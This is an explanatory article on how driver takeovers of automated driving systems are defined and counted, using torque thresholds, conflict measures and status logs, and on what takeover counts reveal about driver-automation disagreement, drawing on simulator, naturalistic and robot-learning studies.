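# Driver takeovers as a measure of human override of automated driving

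## What is a driver takeover?

In a driver takeover, control of a car passes from its driving automation to the driver. Many new cars can hold a lane and keep a set speed or a gap to the vehicle ahead, and the driver can override the automation at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. The car's electronics can record these interventions, so they are easy to count, and researchers, carmakers and regulators treat the counts as evidence about the automation and its users.

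An automated system is steering a car along a two-lane country road at 50 km/h. It moves into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic, and on one of these manoeuvres its path crosses that of a motorcycle it has not detected. There is no warning sound, but the driver sees the motorcycle and takes over by steering away from it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recreated this situation in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of the 24 participants made eight drives with the automation on, and every drive contained one such error. The researchers counted the takeovers and, after each drive, asked participants how well the car had understood their intentions.

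### The levels of automation

Cars differ in how much of the driving they leave to the driver. The usual terms for these differences come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers mostly know as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in when the system cannot go on |
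|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to drive |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
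| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

A level applies to the feature that is on at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a side street. It also describes the role that the design gives to the person, whatever the person does. Someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is being negligent.

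Level 2, or partial automation, depends on the driver stepping in unprompted. According to SAE International's standard, a Level 2 feature can detect and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver therefore has to supervise, which in the standard means watching how the feature performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever driving it leaves undone. In the standard's example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control (the function that keeps a gap to the vehicle in front) is getting too close in a curve, and brakes without being asked to. The "request to intervene", an alert telling the person to take back the driving, has a formal definition only for Level 3. Level 2 cars may well alert their drivers too, but drivers cannot wait for an alert before stepping in.

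Most of the systems that people can buy are Level 2, and the market is not moving away from it quickly. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS, while hands-free versions of Level 2 spread. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which stays with the driver at Level 2 but shifts to the manufacturer at Level 3.

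### Design limits and silent failures

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. One example in the SAE standard is a feature designed only for motorway-type roads, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

Level 3 and 4 systems have to monitor the limits of their domain and refuse to work outside it. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that Level 1 and 2 systems often cannot tell that they have left theirs. Their study, which came largely from Porsche, examined a Level 1 function that sets the car's speed from map data and traffic signs and follows the vehicle ahead. Red traffic lights and junctions where the car must give way fall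 outside its domain, so the driver has to notice that the function will not handle them, and then brake.

Errors also happen inside the domain. A silent failure is an automation error that comes without a warning to the driver, like the missed motorcycle. SAE International describes a contrasting case, in which a camera fault stops a Level 1 steering feature from reliably detecting lane markings. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off. A system that has overlooked a motorcycle has no fault to display, because its sensor data indicate a clear road, so the driver is the only safeguard. SAE's standard does not class a temporary lapse like this as a system failure if it results from the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature.

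### Takeover, override, disengagement, intervention

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which does some harm once anyone starts counting.

An override is any driver input that prevails over the automation, whether or not the automation switches off. A disengagement is the automation's change from on to off, regardless of the cause. The camera fault above produces a disengagement with no override. An override can also occur without a disengagement. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) covers tests and a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. When a driver gently steers from one side of the lane to the other, the Ford and Nissan systems in the study keep working and let the driver choose the position. The same movement makes the Tesla and General Motors systems stop centring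 the car. A Tesla driver must then switch the system back on, whereas the General Motors system can resume by itself once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. The movement is therefore an override in all four makes but interrupts the automation in only two, and whether the General Motors pause counts as a disengagement depends on the analyst's definition. Most of the 1,260 owners surveyed believed that their own system stayed on, including those whose system did not.

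A takeover is a recorded event in which control passes from the automation to the driver. Researchers have to decide which signal in the record marks that change. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used the automation's switch from on to off and identified 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. This is a sensible choice, though the switch often comes late. They reviewed 6,206 of the takeovers by hand, all from periods when the driver was keeping a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation turned off. The log therefore briefly showed automated driving while the driver was already braking or steering. With steering, the length of this delay depends partly on how much force the driver must apply before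 the system turns off.

Intervention is the loosest of the four words. Schwager and colleagues use it mainly for a short takeover after which the driver hands control back. One of their drivers found the car too slow on a winding road, pressed the accelerator through a bend, and then let the system continue. But they also allow for interventions that leave the system in control, such as raising the set speed. The word is best used in this broad sense, to mean anything the driver does to change what the automation is doing.

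"Disengage" can mislead because it can describe either the driver or the system. UN Regulation No. 171, the international rules for Level 2 systems, explains that only systems at Level 3 and above may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task, meaning to withdraw from it. When a Level 2 system disengages, the driver has more to do.

### Who starts the takeover

The driver in the motorcycle example acted without any request from the car, but other takeovers begin with the automation. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener divide handovers to the driver into scheduled handovers, which are known in advance (such as at a motorway exit), imminent handovers, which occur when the system suddenly encounters something it cannot handle, and handovers that the driver initiates.

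Most laboratory research has studied takeovers requested by the system. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, an alert sounds, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to respond. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines "takeover time" as the time from the start of the request to the driver's significant intentional intervention. Wang and Zhou cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time, and another paper in which takeover times in uncritical situations ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

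Takeover time measures how many seconds a driver takes to respond to an alert, while a takeover count measures how often the driver steps in per drive, per hour or per kilometre. A driver could answer every alert within two seconds and hardly ever touch the wheel otherwise, while a slower driver corrects the car at every bend. Researchers can't measure takeover time the same way at Level 2, because without a request there is no moment to start timing from. Wang and Zhou therefore timed the driver's first action relative to the switch-off.

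This leaves a gap in the evidence most needed for Level 2. Schwager and colleagues note that at low levels of automation drivers start far more takeovers than systems request, yet only a few researchers have analysed them. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) made a similar complaint in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* and tested 16 drivers in a simulator. When a recorded voice asked them to take over, the drivers needed 4.98 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel and press a button. When they started the takeover themselves, they needed 9.51 seconds, counting from the moment they put down their other task. The result is useful for understanding pace, but the drivers took the initiative only in a limited sense, since the experimenters had told them to take over after completing 280 rounds of an on-screen search game. Nobody took the wheel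 because the car was doing something wrong. Evidence about how often that happens has to come from cars in ordinary use, or from simulators like the one in Delft where the automation errs and no alarm sounds.

### Traded control and haptic shared control

How a takeover feels to the driver depends on how the designers have divided authority over the steering. In traded control, authority switches between the driver and the automation, so only one of them steers at a time. George and colleagues used traded control in one version of their simulator. Pushing the wheel harder than a small threshold reduced the automation's steering to zero, so a driver avoiding a motorcycle steered alone. After the driver had eased off for more than a second, the automation gradually regained full control of the steering.

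In haptic shared control ("haptic" means through touch), the driver and the automation both apply torque, or twisting force, to the steering wheel at the same time. The Delft participants also drove this way. A driver steering away from the motorcycle felt the wheel pull back towards the automation's path and had to apply more torque than the automation did. Where the driver was already following that path, the pull would have felt like light guidance. Maggi and colleagues discuss another use of the method, in which the system gradually reduces its guiding torque to hand control back to the driver.

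Takeovers are hard to count when control shifts gradually. Wintersberger and colleagues ask when exactly the handover has occurred if there is no sharp boundary between automated and manual driving. Traded control has such a boundary, but under haptic shared control the driver may be correcting the car all the time, so researchers must define a takeover before they can count any.

### Four ways to read a count

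Trust is an attitude, the driver's belief that the automation will serve the driver's goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of engaging the automation and leaving it in control. A log records reliance, from which researchers can at best infer trust. Meaningful human control is a standard from the ethics of automated systems. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that responsibility for its behaviour be traceable to a person.

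Suppose a driver takes over five times on one trip. George and colleagues assumed that drivers do this when the automation's behaviour does not match their intentions. On that assumption, the count measures misalignment, a difference between what the automation does and what the driver intends or prefers. The five takeovers could instead indicate distrust, if the driver grabs the wheel for fear of what the car might do next, even when it would have done nothing wrong. They could also indicate human control, since a driver who keeps stepping in is able to intervene, and the Delft researchers expected participants who took over more often to feel more responsible for the driving. A company or regulator that tracks the number of takeovers across many cars and several years may ignore these distinctions and use it to measure how mature the technology is, with fewer takeovers meaning a better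 system.

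## How does a push on the steering wheel become a counted takeover?

The force a driver applies to the steering wheel varies continuously, so counting takeovers requires a rule for deciding when one has occurred. The rule has to specify how hard the driver must push, how long the driver must let go before another push counts separately, and whether the direction of the push matters. Two teams can apply different rules to the same drive and report different numbers of takeovers without either making a mistake.

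### The Delft rule for traded control

The rule that George and colleagues used for traded control is simple enough to follow step by step:

1. The simulator continuously measures the torque that the driver applies to the wheel.
2. The software compares this torque with a threshold of 0.2 N m.
3. If the torque is above the threshold, the automation's authority over the steering falls to zero. This is the takeover.
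4. The automation stays out of the steering for as long as the driver keeps pushing, and for one second after the torque has dropped below the threshold. If the driver pushes again within that second, the wait starts afresh.
5. Once the torque has stayed low for more than a second, the automation's own torque gradually builds up to full authority. A push above 0.2 N m, even during the build-up, takes control away again and adds another takeover.

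A very light push is enough to reach 0.2 N m. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel, so on a wheel with a radius of 19 cm the driver needs to apply about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. George and colleagues call both of their control modes simple versions, chosen because they expected drivers to experience them differently. They do not present their settings as typical of production cars.

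The one-second wait has a large effect on the count. Suppose a driver's torque hovers around the threshold, at 0.19 N m one moment and 0.21 N m the next. Without the wait, the software would record a string of takeovers for one gentle correction. Engineers call this technique "debouncing", after electrical switches whose contacts bounce when pressed. It also merges two separate corrections into one if they are less than a second apart. George and colleagues define a takeover by a torque high enough to disengage the automation. During the wait the automation is already disengaged, so another push presumably adds nothing to the count.

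The rule also ignores how long a takeover lasts. In a Delft drive of about 103 seconds, a driver who held the wheel at a steady 0.25 N m throughout would have counted as taking over once, while someone who tapped it ten times would have counted as taking over ten times, despite leaving most of the steering to the automation. A low count can therefore come from a driver who hardly used the automation, which the researcher would see by also looking at the time spent in each state.

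The Delft researchers wanted to isolate steering, so they gave participants no working pedals, and every takeover in the experiment was a steering takeover. The takeover threshold also affected measured reaction times. The team started the clock when the automation's torque began to change faster than 0.18 N m per second and stopped it at the driver's first detectable response. Under traded control, that response was the change of authority, so a higher takeover threshold would have made the same drivers look slower.

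### Counting conflicts under haptic shared control

Under haptic shared control authority never switches, so step 3 has no equivalent. George and colleagues counted the onset of steering conflict instead, which they calculated from the two torques on the wheel. If torque to the left is positive and torque to the right is negative, then

conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

whenever the torques are above 0.2 N m in size and point in opposite directions. In all other cases the conflict is zero. If the driver applies 0.4 N m to the left and the automation 0.5 N m to the right, the product is −0.2 and the conflict is therefore 0.2. If both of them steer to the left, the product is positive, which means that they agree, and there is no conflict. The researchers counted a takeover each time the conflict rose from zero to a positive value.

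The word "takeover" covers two kinds of event in the same study. Under traded control, direction does not matter, so a driver who turns the wheel the same way as the automation, but a little further, has taken over. Under haptic shared control, the same movement does not count because the driver is not opposing the automation. The conflict rule as George and colleagues describe it also has no one-second wait, so a driver who pushes, relaxes and pushes again within a second can add two takeovers where the traded-control rule would give one.

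Under haptic shared control, the automation can also trigger a counted takeover. For example, a driver may be holding the wheel slightly to the left, at a constant 0.3 N m, while the automation is also steering left. If the automation then begins to steer right, the conflict jumps from zero to a positive value and the count goes up by one, although the driver has done nothing new. This is a reasonable way to detect a disagreement, and perhaps a better one than a bare torque threshold, but it fits the ordinary meaning of taking over poorly.

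The researchers found more takeovers under haptic shared control than under traded control, as they had expected. Some of that difference may come from the two counting rules.

### Six pushes and four counts

In an invented example, a driver pushes the wheel six times in about a minute. Each push lasts 0.3 seconds and, for simplicity, stays at its peak torque throughout. The automation's own torque is above 0.2 N m for the whole minute. The push at 25 seconds goes in the direction the automation is steering, and the other five go against it.

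| Push starts at | Peak torque | 0.2 N m threshold, no wait | 0.2 N m threshold, one-second wait | 2 N m threshold | Conflict onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.15 N m | No | No | No | No |
| 12 s | 0.3 N m | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12.8 s | 0.4 N m | Yes | Part of the takeover at 12 s | No | Yes |
| 25 s | 1.0 N m | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 40 s | 2.5 N m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 52 s | 0.25 N m | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
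| **Takeovers** | | **5** | **4** | **1** | **4** |

The threshold alone gives five takeovers. Adding the one-second wait gives four, because the push at 12 seconds ends at 12.3 and the next begins half a second later. A threshold of 2 N m leaves only the hard push at 40 seconds.

The conflict rule also counts four takeovers, but a different four. It counts the pushes at 12 and 12.8 seconds separately and leaves out the one at 25 seconds. Comparing only the totals would hide the fact that the two rules classify two of the six pushes differently.

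The example also suggests that a takeover count is most sensitive to changes in the threshold when the threshold is low. With no wait, raising the threshold from just under 0.15 N m to 0.4 N m reduces the count from six to two. Raising it from 0.4 N m to 2 N m removes only one more. The figures are made up, but the pattern should hold wherever drivers push the wheel lightly more often than they push it hard.

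### Counting from the car's status log

Outside the simulator, researchers often cannot set the threshold and may not know what it is, but they can still see whether the automation is on or off. ADAS-TO, a dataset of takeovers in ordinary driving, uses this on/off status to identify them (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems).

The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on a small device behind the windscreen. In some of the cars openpilot drives, while in others it only records and the factory system steers and controls the speed. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented a first version of the dataset in March 2026, with 15,659 takeovers and 327 drivers. Wang and Zhou analysed an enlarged version with 16,446 takeovers, in which factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips. Some of the recordings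 cover the daily driving of four experienced drivers, and openpilot enthusiasts shared much of the rest. The March version identifies drivers by recording device, so two people who share a car presumably appear as one driver.

Wang and colleagues define a takeover as a change in the automation's status from on to off. To remove noise, they require the automation to have been on continuously for at least 1.0 second before the change and to stay off continuously for at least 1.0 second after it. They also merge flickers shorter than 0.5 seconds into the surrounding state. They cut a clip around each takeover, from ten seconds before the change to ten seconds after it. They removed 46 clips from the first version because they resulted from system errors or invalid gear states.

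The time limits in ADAS-TO exist only in the analysis, so Wang and colleagues could change them and get a different count from the same recordings. The one-second wait in Delft is slightly similar, but it was part of how the car drove, and participants could feel when the automation was absent and when it returned.

Because the log rule needs only a change of status, it takes in events that the Delft rule would never register. Many begin with a pedal. Wang and colleagues labelled each takeover with the first driver input they found in a window from 0.2 seconds before the change of status to 0.5 seconds after it:

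| First input in the window | Share of takeovers |
|---|---|
| Brake | 39.6% |
| Steering | 25.3% |
| Accelerator | 13.5% |
| Several at once | 7.9% |
| None ("System") | 13.7% |

More than half of the takeovers began with the brake or accelerator alone. A count based on steering torque would miss these unless the driver also turned the wheel.

Wang and colleagues use the "System" label for disengagements that the automation started. But as Wang and Zhou point out, a driver can also cancel the automation with a button or a stalk, which leaves no trace in the pedal or steering signals. The labelling rule therefore puts a driver who presses "cancel" before a motorway exit in the same category as a car whose camera has failed. Conversely, if the automation switches itself off and the driver takes the wheel 0.4 seconds later, the label will be "steering", although the driver was only reacting.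 These errors don't change the total number of takeovers, but they make the share that drivers started less certain than a figure with one decimal place suggests.

The rule can also miss overrides. Wang and colleagues treat the automation as on if either openpilot or the factory system is on, and in 19.0% of the clips in the March version both had been active. If a driver overrides one system while the other stays on, the combined status doesn't change and no takeover is counted. Short overrides are missed too. Suppose the car in the invented example suspends its steering only while the driver is pushing. Five of the six pushes cross the 0.2 N m threshold and suspend the steering for 0.3 seconds each. The ADAS-TO rule merges all five as flickers, so the count is zero. If the car instead behaves like the traded-control version of the Delft simulator, every interruption lasts longer than a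 second and the same rule gives a count of four.

### The driver's first action and the switch-off

In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the gap by subtracting the time the driver first braked or steered from the time of the switch-off. They counted steering as active only when the log recorded the driver pressing on the wheel and the wheel was turning faster than 2 degrees per second. They left out the accelerator because pressing it overrides some systems and disengages others.

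The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is less time than a blink takes.

That delay depends on the car as well as the driver. Suppose a driver turns the wheel with a torque that grows by 2 N m every second. A system with a threshold of 0.2 N m switches off after 0.1 seconds, and one with a threshold of 2 N m switches off after a full second, although the driver's movement is the same. Wang and Zhou therefore attribute the order of events to both the driver's actions and the system's disengagement logic. A longer delay between the driver's action and disengagement in one make of car would not show that its drivers were quicker to notice a problem.

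In the March version of the dataset, 61.7% of the clips came from logs with ten readings per second, and the rest from logs with a hundred. Readings in the slower logs are 0.1 seconds apart, which is longer than the median lead. If the enlarged version has a similar mix, the recordings cannot resolve many of the shortest leads. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who measures timing should report how sensitive the result is to the logging rate. It seems safe to conclude that drivers often begin to act just before the automation goes off. The figure of 65.6% probably deserves less confidence, because a small timing error could reverse the order of two events that happened almost together.

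None of this matters much for a count, since the total includes the takeover whether the driver was early or late. It matters more to an investigator who wants to know who was steering at a particular instant.

### What the push switches off

A car's designers also decide what a steering input does once it crosses the threshold. It can cancel both automated steering and speed control, so that the driver suddenly has to do both. It can cancel only the automated steering, which takes the car from Level 2 to Level 1. Or it can suspend the automated steering briefly and let it resume automatically, as in Delft.

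The four makes in the IIHS tests described earlier could produce very different counts. Suppose one driver in each make steers gently around the same ten potholes. The Ford and Nissan systems keep working, so a status log may show no takeovers for their drivers. It may show up to ten for the General Motors driver, depending on how long the system pauses each time and whether the analyst counts a pause as "off".

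The Tesla driver has to restore the system by hand, so the count depends on whether the driver does. A driver who switches it back on after every pothole makes ten takeovers. A driver who gets tired of doing so and leaves it off after the first one makes a single takeover, because nobody can take over from a system that is already off. The more annoying the interruption, the more likely the low count. The same applies to the six pushes in the invented example. With a threshold of 0.2 N m and a system that stays off until the driver restores it, a driver who never restores it takes over once, at 12 seconds, and drives manually after that.

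According to Wang and Zhou, braking commonly switches off the speed control, while pressing the accelerator may override the system briefly or disengage it. Speeding up to let somebody merge behind might therefore count as a takeover in one car but not in another.

### Choosing a threshold

Published thresholds are hard to compare. The code of openpilot has separate settings for each make. The page for Ford cars, *selfdrive.car.ford package*, lists a "steering driver allowance" of 1.0, without a unit. If the unit is the newton metre, which seems likely, the figure is five times the Delft threshold. One published version of the settings for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars has a steering threshold of 150 for most models and 250 for those with a newer type of internal data network. No driver could twist a steering wheel with 150 newton metres of torque, so these values are presumably readings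 on the scale of the car's own sensor. Without a conversion, nobody can tell whether 150 in a Hyundai is a firmer push than 1.0 in a Ford.

ADAS-TO, which covers 23 makes in its enlarged version, records the steering signal as a yes or no. That signal presumably depends on settings of this kind, so the force that counts as a driver pressing on the wheel may differ between makes.

A low torque threshold lets the driver take control with little effort, but it also makes accidental overrides more likely. A driver may rest a hand on one side of the wheel, brush it with a knee or reach across to the passenger seat. Checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel also cause some accidental overrides. Many cars do this by sensing small torques, so the driver has to push hard enough to satisfy the check but not hard enough to switch the automation off. This is more difficult when the two thresholds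 are close together.

A car sometimes registers a push on the steering wheel that the driver never made. *False positive request detection* (Liu, Yamamoto and Bao, 2025), a patent assigned to Toyota, describes a way to detect a false request to disengage a vehicle control system. The method checks how fast the angle of a road wheel is changing and also uses a difference between steering angles. One likely reason for such a check is the steering wheel's inertia, which can twist the column slightly when the automation turns the steering quickly. A sensor there may register this as torque from the driver, so a sharp bend could produce an apparent override even when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

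A high threshold screens out most of these events, but the driver then has to push harder and for longer before the automation yields, and may feel that the car is resisting. In the Delft experiment, participants who described such resistance said it reduced their sense of control. After a few experiences like this on a real road, a driver might decide that small corrections are not worth the effort and let the car run closer to the kerb than they would like. The log would then contain few takeovers, and an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the driver was satisfied.

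What the driver feels depends on both the switch-off threshold and the torque that the automation applies. If designers limit the automation's steering torque to 1 N m and set the threshold at 3 N m, a driver who pushes against it with 2 N m decides where the car goes, but the status remains "on". In the terms used here, the driver has overridden the automation without a disengagement. A system with a strong torque and a low threshold switches off at a light push, before the driver feels its full torque.

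Both quantities matter for safety. A modern power-steering motor can be strong enough to overpower the driver, so manufacturers have to restrict the commands the automation can send it. comma.ai, which develops openpilot, states in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that the driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately, and that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. A threshold alone cannot guarantee this, because even if a light touch is enough to take over, the car may swerve before the driver can react.

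Regulators have had to decide whether to state such requirements in words or numbers. In 2016, draft provisions on automatic steering for UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention of steering control" so that the driver could still steer. The draft sentence gave excessive steering torque as an example but did not define how much torque was excessive. In its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for objective thresholds to ensure that drivers could safely override the system.

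A limit of this kind is easy to check, because a test engineer can attach a gauge to the wheel. But an upper limit on the force a driver needs only protects drivers from having to push too hard to take over. It sets no minimum force, so two cars that both comply can produce very different numbers of accidental takeovers.

No single torque threshold can remove both kinds of error if accidental pushes are sometimes harder than deliberate ones. In the invented example, suppose the 0.15 N m push at 5 seconds was a deliberate attempt to give a cyclist more room, and the 0.25 N m push at 52 seconds was a bump from the driver's elbow. Any threshold low enough to detect the first push would also detect the second. To tell them apart, the designer needs other information, such as how long the push lasts or whether the driver is looking at the road. An analyst trying to tell them apart later usually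 has less information, since a log may contain only the time at which the automation turned off.

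## Why is a takeover read as a sign of misalignment?

A takeover is read as a sign of misalignment because it takes effort, while leaving the car alone takes none. The driver has to push against the wheel or move a foot to a pedal, and then do some of the driving. On this reasoning, a driver who takes over must prefer another course to the automation's by enough to make the effort worthwhile. If that is true of every takeover, a drive with ten takeovers contained more disagreement than a drive with two.

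### The rule as a formula

The argument assumes that a driver takes over when

expected benefit of correcting > cost of acting

The benefit is the difference between two values, both as the driver judges them: the value of what the driver would do, and the value of what the driver expects the automation to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, turn this rule into a probability. They work on teaching robots rather than on driving, but their model fits a driver and a car just as well:

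P(takeover) = Φ(benefit − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) equal to 0.5. The table applies the formula to two imaginary cars, one with a light steering wheel and one with a heavy one. The units are arbitrary.

| Benefit of correcting | Light wheel (c = 1) | Heavy wheel (c = 2) |
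|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |

Within each column, a larger disagreement makes a takeover more likely, which fits the reading of a takeover as a sign of misalignment. But a driver with a benefit of 2 in the heavy car is no more likely to take over than a driver with a benefit of 1 in the light car. In the top row, even a driver with nothing to gain sometimes takes over, because the model allows for some randomness in people's decisions.

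The benefit also depends on what is at stake. In an example from Korkmaz and Bıyık, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if the robot's motion is the same. Similarly, a driver may correct a 30 cm drift towards a lorry but ignore the same drift towards an empty verge. A takeover count therefore gives more weight to disagreements that matter to the driver. This may be what a researcher wants, but the count does not measure how far apart the two paths are.

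Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. A driver who wrongly expects the car to hit a motorcycle will take over even if the car was about to steer around it.

### What the formula requires of the driver

A driver has to notice what the automation is doing before disagreeing with it. Someone reading a text message may not see the car drift over a lane marking, and the log will then contain no sign of disagreement. George and colleagues warned their participants that the automation might falsely detect objects and cause collisions, and told them to intervene when it behaved unsafely. These instructions probably made them more watchful than most commuters.

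The driver also has to be able to act. A Delft participant who found 50 km/h too fast for a bend could not slow down, because the pedals did not work. If they steered differently to compensate, the software would have counted that as a disagreement about steering.

A takeover can be read as a sign of misalignment only if the driver meant to take over. In the Porsche study described earlier, Schwager and colleagues asked drivers to record a spoken reason for each intervention, and 2.3% of the interventions were unintentional. That is a small share, but the function controlled only speed, so a hand resting on the steering wheel could not override it.

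Finally, the driver's threshold for acting has to stay the same across whatever the researcher compares. This is the hardest requirement to meet, since c can change with the driver's mood, tiredness or experience. In pre-tests for the Porsche study, drivers new to the function used it cautiously and began to correct it to suit their taste only once they knew it better. Such drivers might therefore intervene more often over the first few weeks even if the car drove the same way throughout.

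Inattention and missing pedals make the count too low, and accidental pushes make it too high. A changing threshold can do either.

### An assumption and its predictions

George and colleagues assumed that takeovers reflect misalignment, so they predicted that participants would give lower ratings after drives with more takeovers. Participants rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 10: that the vehicle had understood their intentions, and that they and the vehicle had worked together towards the same goal. The assumption can therefore be tested against what drivers report.

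The number of takeovers in the experiment may overstate the number of disagreements, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path and did not learn from corrections. A participant who wanted to pass every vehicle with more room had to correct the car at each one, so a single lasting disagreement could produce a dozen takeovers. *Learning Robot Objectives* (2017) describes the same problem in robots that people push by hand. If the robot treats a push as a disturbance and returns to its original path, the person has to keep pushing. The paper proposes that the robot instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants.

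### Learning from interventions

Interactive imitation learning uses this idea to train machines. A person corrects a machine when necessary as it attempts a task, and software uses the corrections to improve it. In 2020, *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, extended the method to also learn from the times when the person does not intervene.

They assume that the person considers some actions in some situations good enough. While the robot keeps to these, the person leaves it alone, even if they would have done something different. As soon as it strays, they take over and bring it back. The software then draws three conclusions:

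- Where the person did not intervene, the robot's actions were good enough.
- Just before an intervention, the robot's actions were bad.
- During an intervention, the person's actions are the ones to copy.

The software expresses this mathematically by assigning a cost Q to each action in each situation. Good-enough actions must cost no more than a threshold B, and bad ones must cost more than B. During an intervention, the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

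Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. With this method, the car learned to avoid collisions after 311 time steps of human control. A rival method that copied only the person's corrections needed 223, but the car weaved. Its steering had a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. The corrections were mostly abrupt recoveries and included few examples of smooth driving, which the new method got from the periods without intervention.

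On this model, a drive without takeovers shows only that the car never did anything bad enough to make the driver act. The driver may still have disliked much of the drive.

The same work shows that the number of takeovers depends strongly on the threshold for intervening. In simulation, the researchers replaced the human expert with a program that had fixed preferences, and varied only how bad an action had to be before the program intervened. With the same preferences, such a program would be in control all the time if the threshold were low enough, and would hardly ever intervene if it were high enough. In the tests with the physical car, the researchers instructed the human expert to be as consistent as possible. They acknowledge that their approach works when the expert is consistent, and leave less consistent experts to future research.

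### Late and unnecessary takeovers

Drivers on public roads have no such instructions. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to full-size cars in *Improving While Deployed*, using 11,162 recorded takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They expect some drivers to intervene too late and others to intervene when the car's plan was reasonable. A driving model that copies late swerves learns to swerve late, and it may unlearn good manoeuvres if it copies unnecessary corrections.

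Their method therefore edits the recordings before the model learns from them. For the moments before each takeover, the software generates alternative paths. Some are the driver's correction moved earlier in steps of half a second, and others are variations on paths the model had planned. A second program scores all of them. In the last six seconds before a takeover, the best alternative replaces the recorded path only if it scores clearly higher.

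The original model succeeded in 70.87% of tests in computer reconstructions of real road scenes. Training it to directly copy the recorded driving raised this to 75.30%, and the new method raised it to 81.60%. The improvement from copying alone suggests that the takeover recordings contained useful information about what the car was doing wrong. The new method's larger gain fits the view that drivers give this information late and imperfectly, although some of that gain may come from the model's own alternative paths rather than from correcting the drivers' timing.

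The recordings also show how broad "misalignment" can be. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeover logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. A driver who takes over because the car has missed a right turn may have no complaint about how it steers or brakes.

*TakeAD* (2025) avoids the problem of unreliable drivers by using an expert program that runs in the background and takes over when certain conditions are met. The program's designers set its threshold, so it is stable, which makes the takeovers easier to learn from. However, these takeovers provide no evidence about whether human drivers behave this way.

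### Driving-style mismatch

If takeovers reflect preferences, they should be more common when the car's driving style suits the driver less. Ma and Zhang (2021) studied automated driving styles, drivers' own styles and takeovers in fully automated vehicles. According to the review in Schwager and colleagues' Porsche study, Ma and Zhang found that drivers prefer an automated style close to their own, so aggressive drivers want an aggressive car. Other studies in the review found that both aggressive and defensive drivers prefer a defensive car. Most of this research used simulators or put participants in a passenger seat, which may explain some of the disagreement.

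The conflict leaves it unclear what researchers should compare the car with. A car that brakes earlier than its owner does may match the owner's driving poorly and still be exactly what the owner wants from automation.

Schwager and colleagues also list Ma and Zhang among the researchers who treat interventions as a sign of dissatisfaction. As far as they knew, no one had yet shown that the two were correlated, so they looked for this correlation on real roads. For a week, 17 drivers commuted in cars with the speed-control function switched on, covering 4,334 km in total. The drivers intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

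Personal preference accounted for 53.7% of the interventions when each driver was weighted equally. The most common type was changing the speed on a straight road (25.6% of the total), followed by changing it for a curve, turn or roundabout (14.4%). Other causes included traffic that the function was not designed to handle.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the function. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions within the operational design domain and −0.32 for those outside it, but the second was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers may be more lenient about situations the system was never designed for. That is plausible, but 17 drivers are too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

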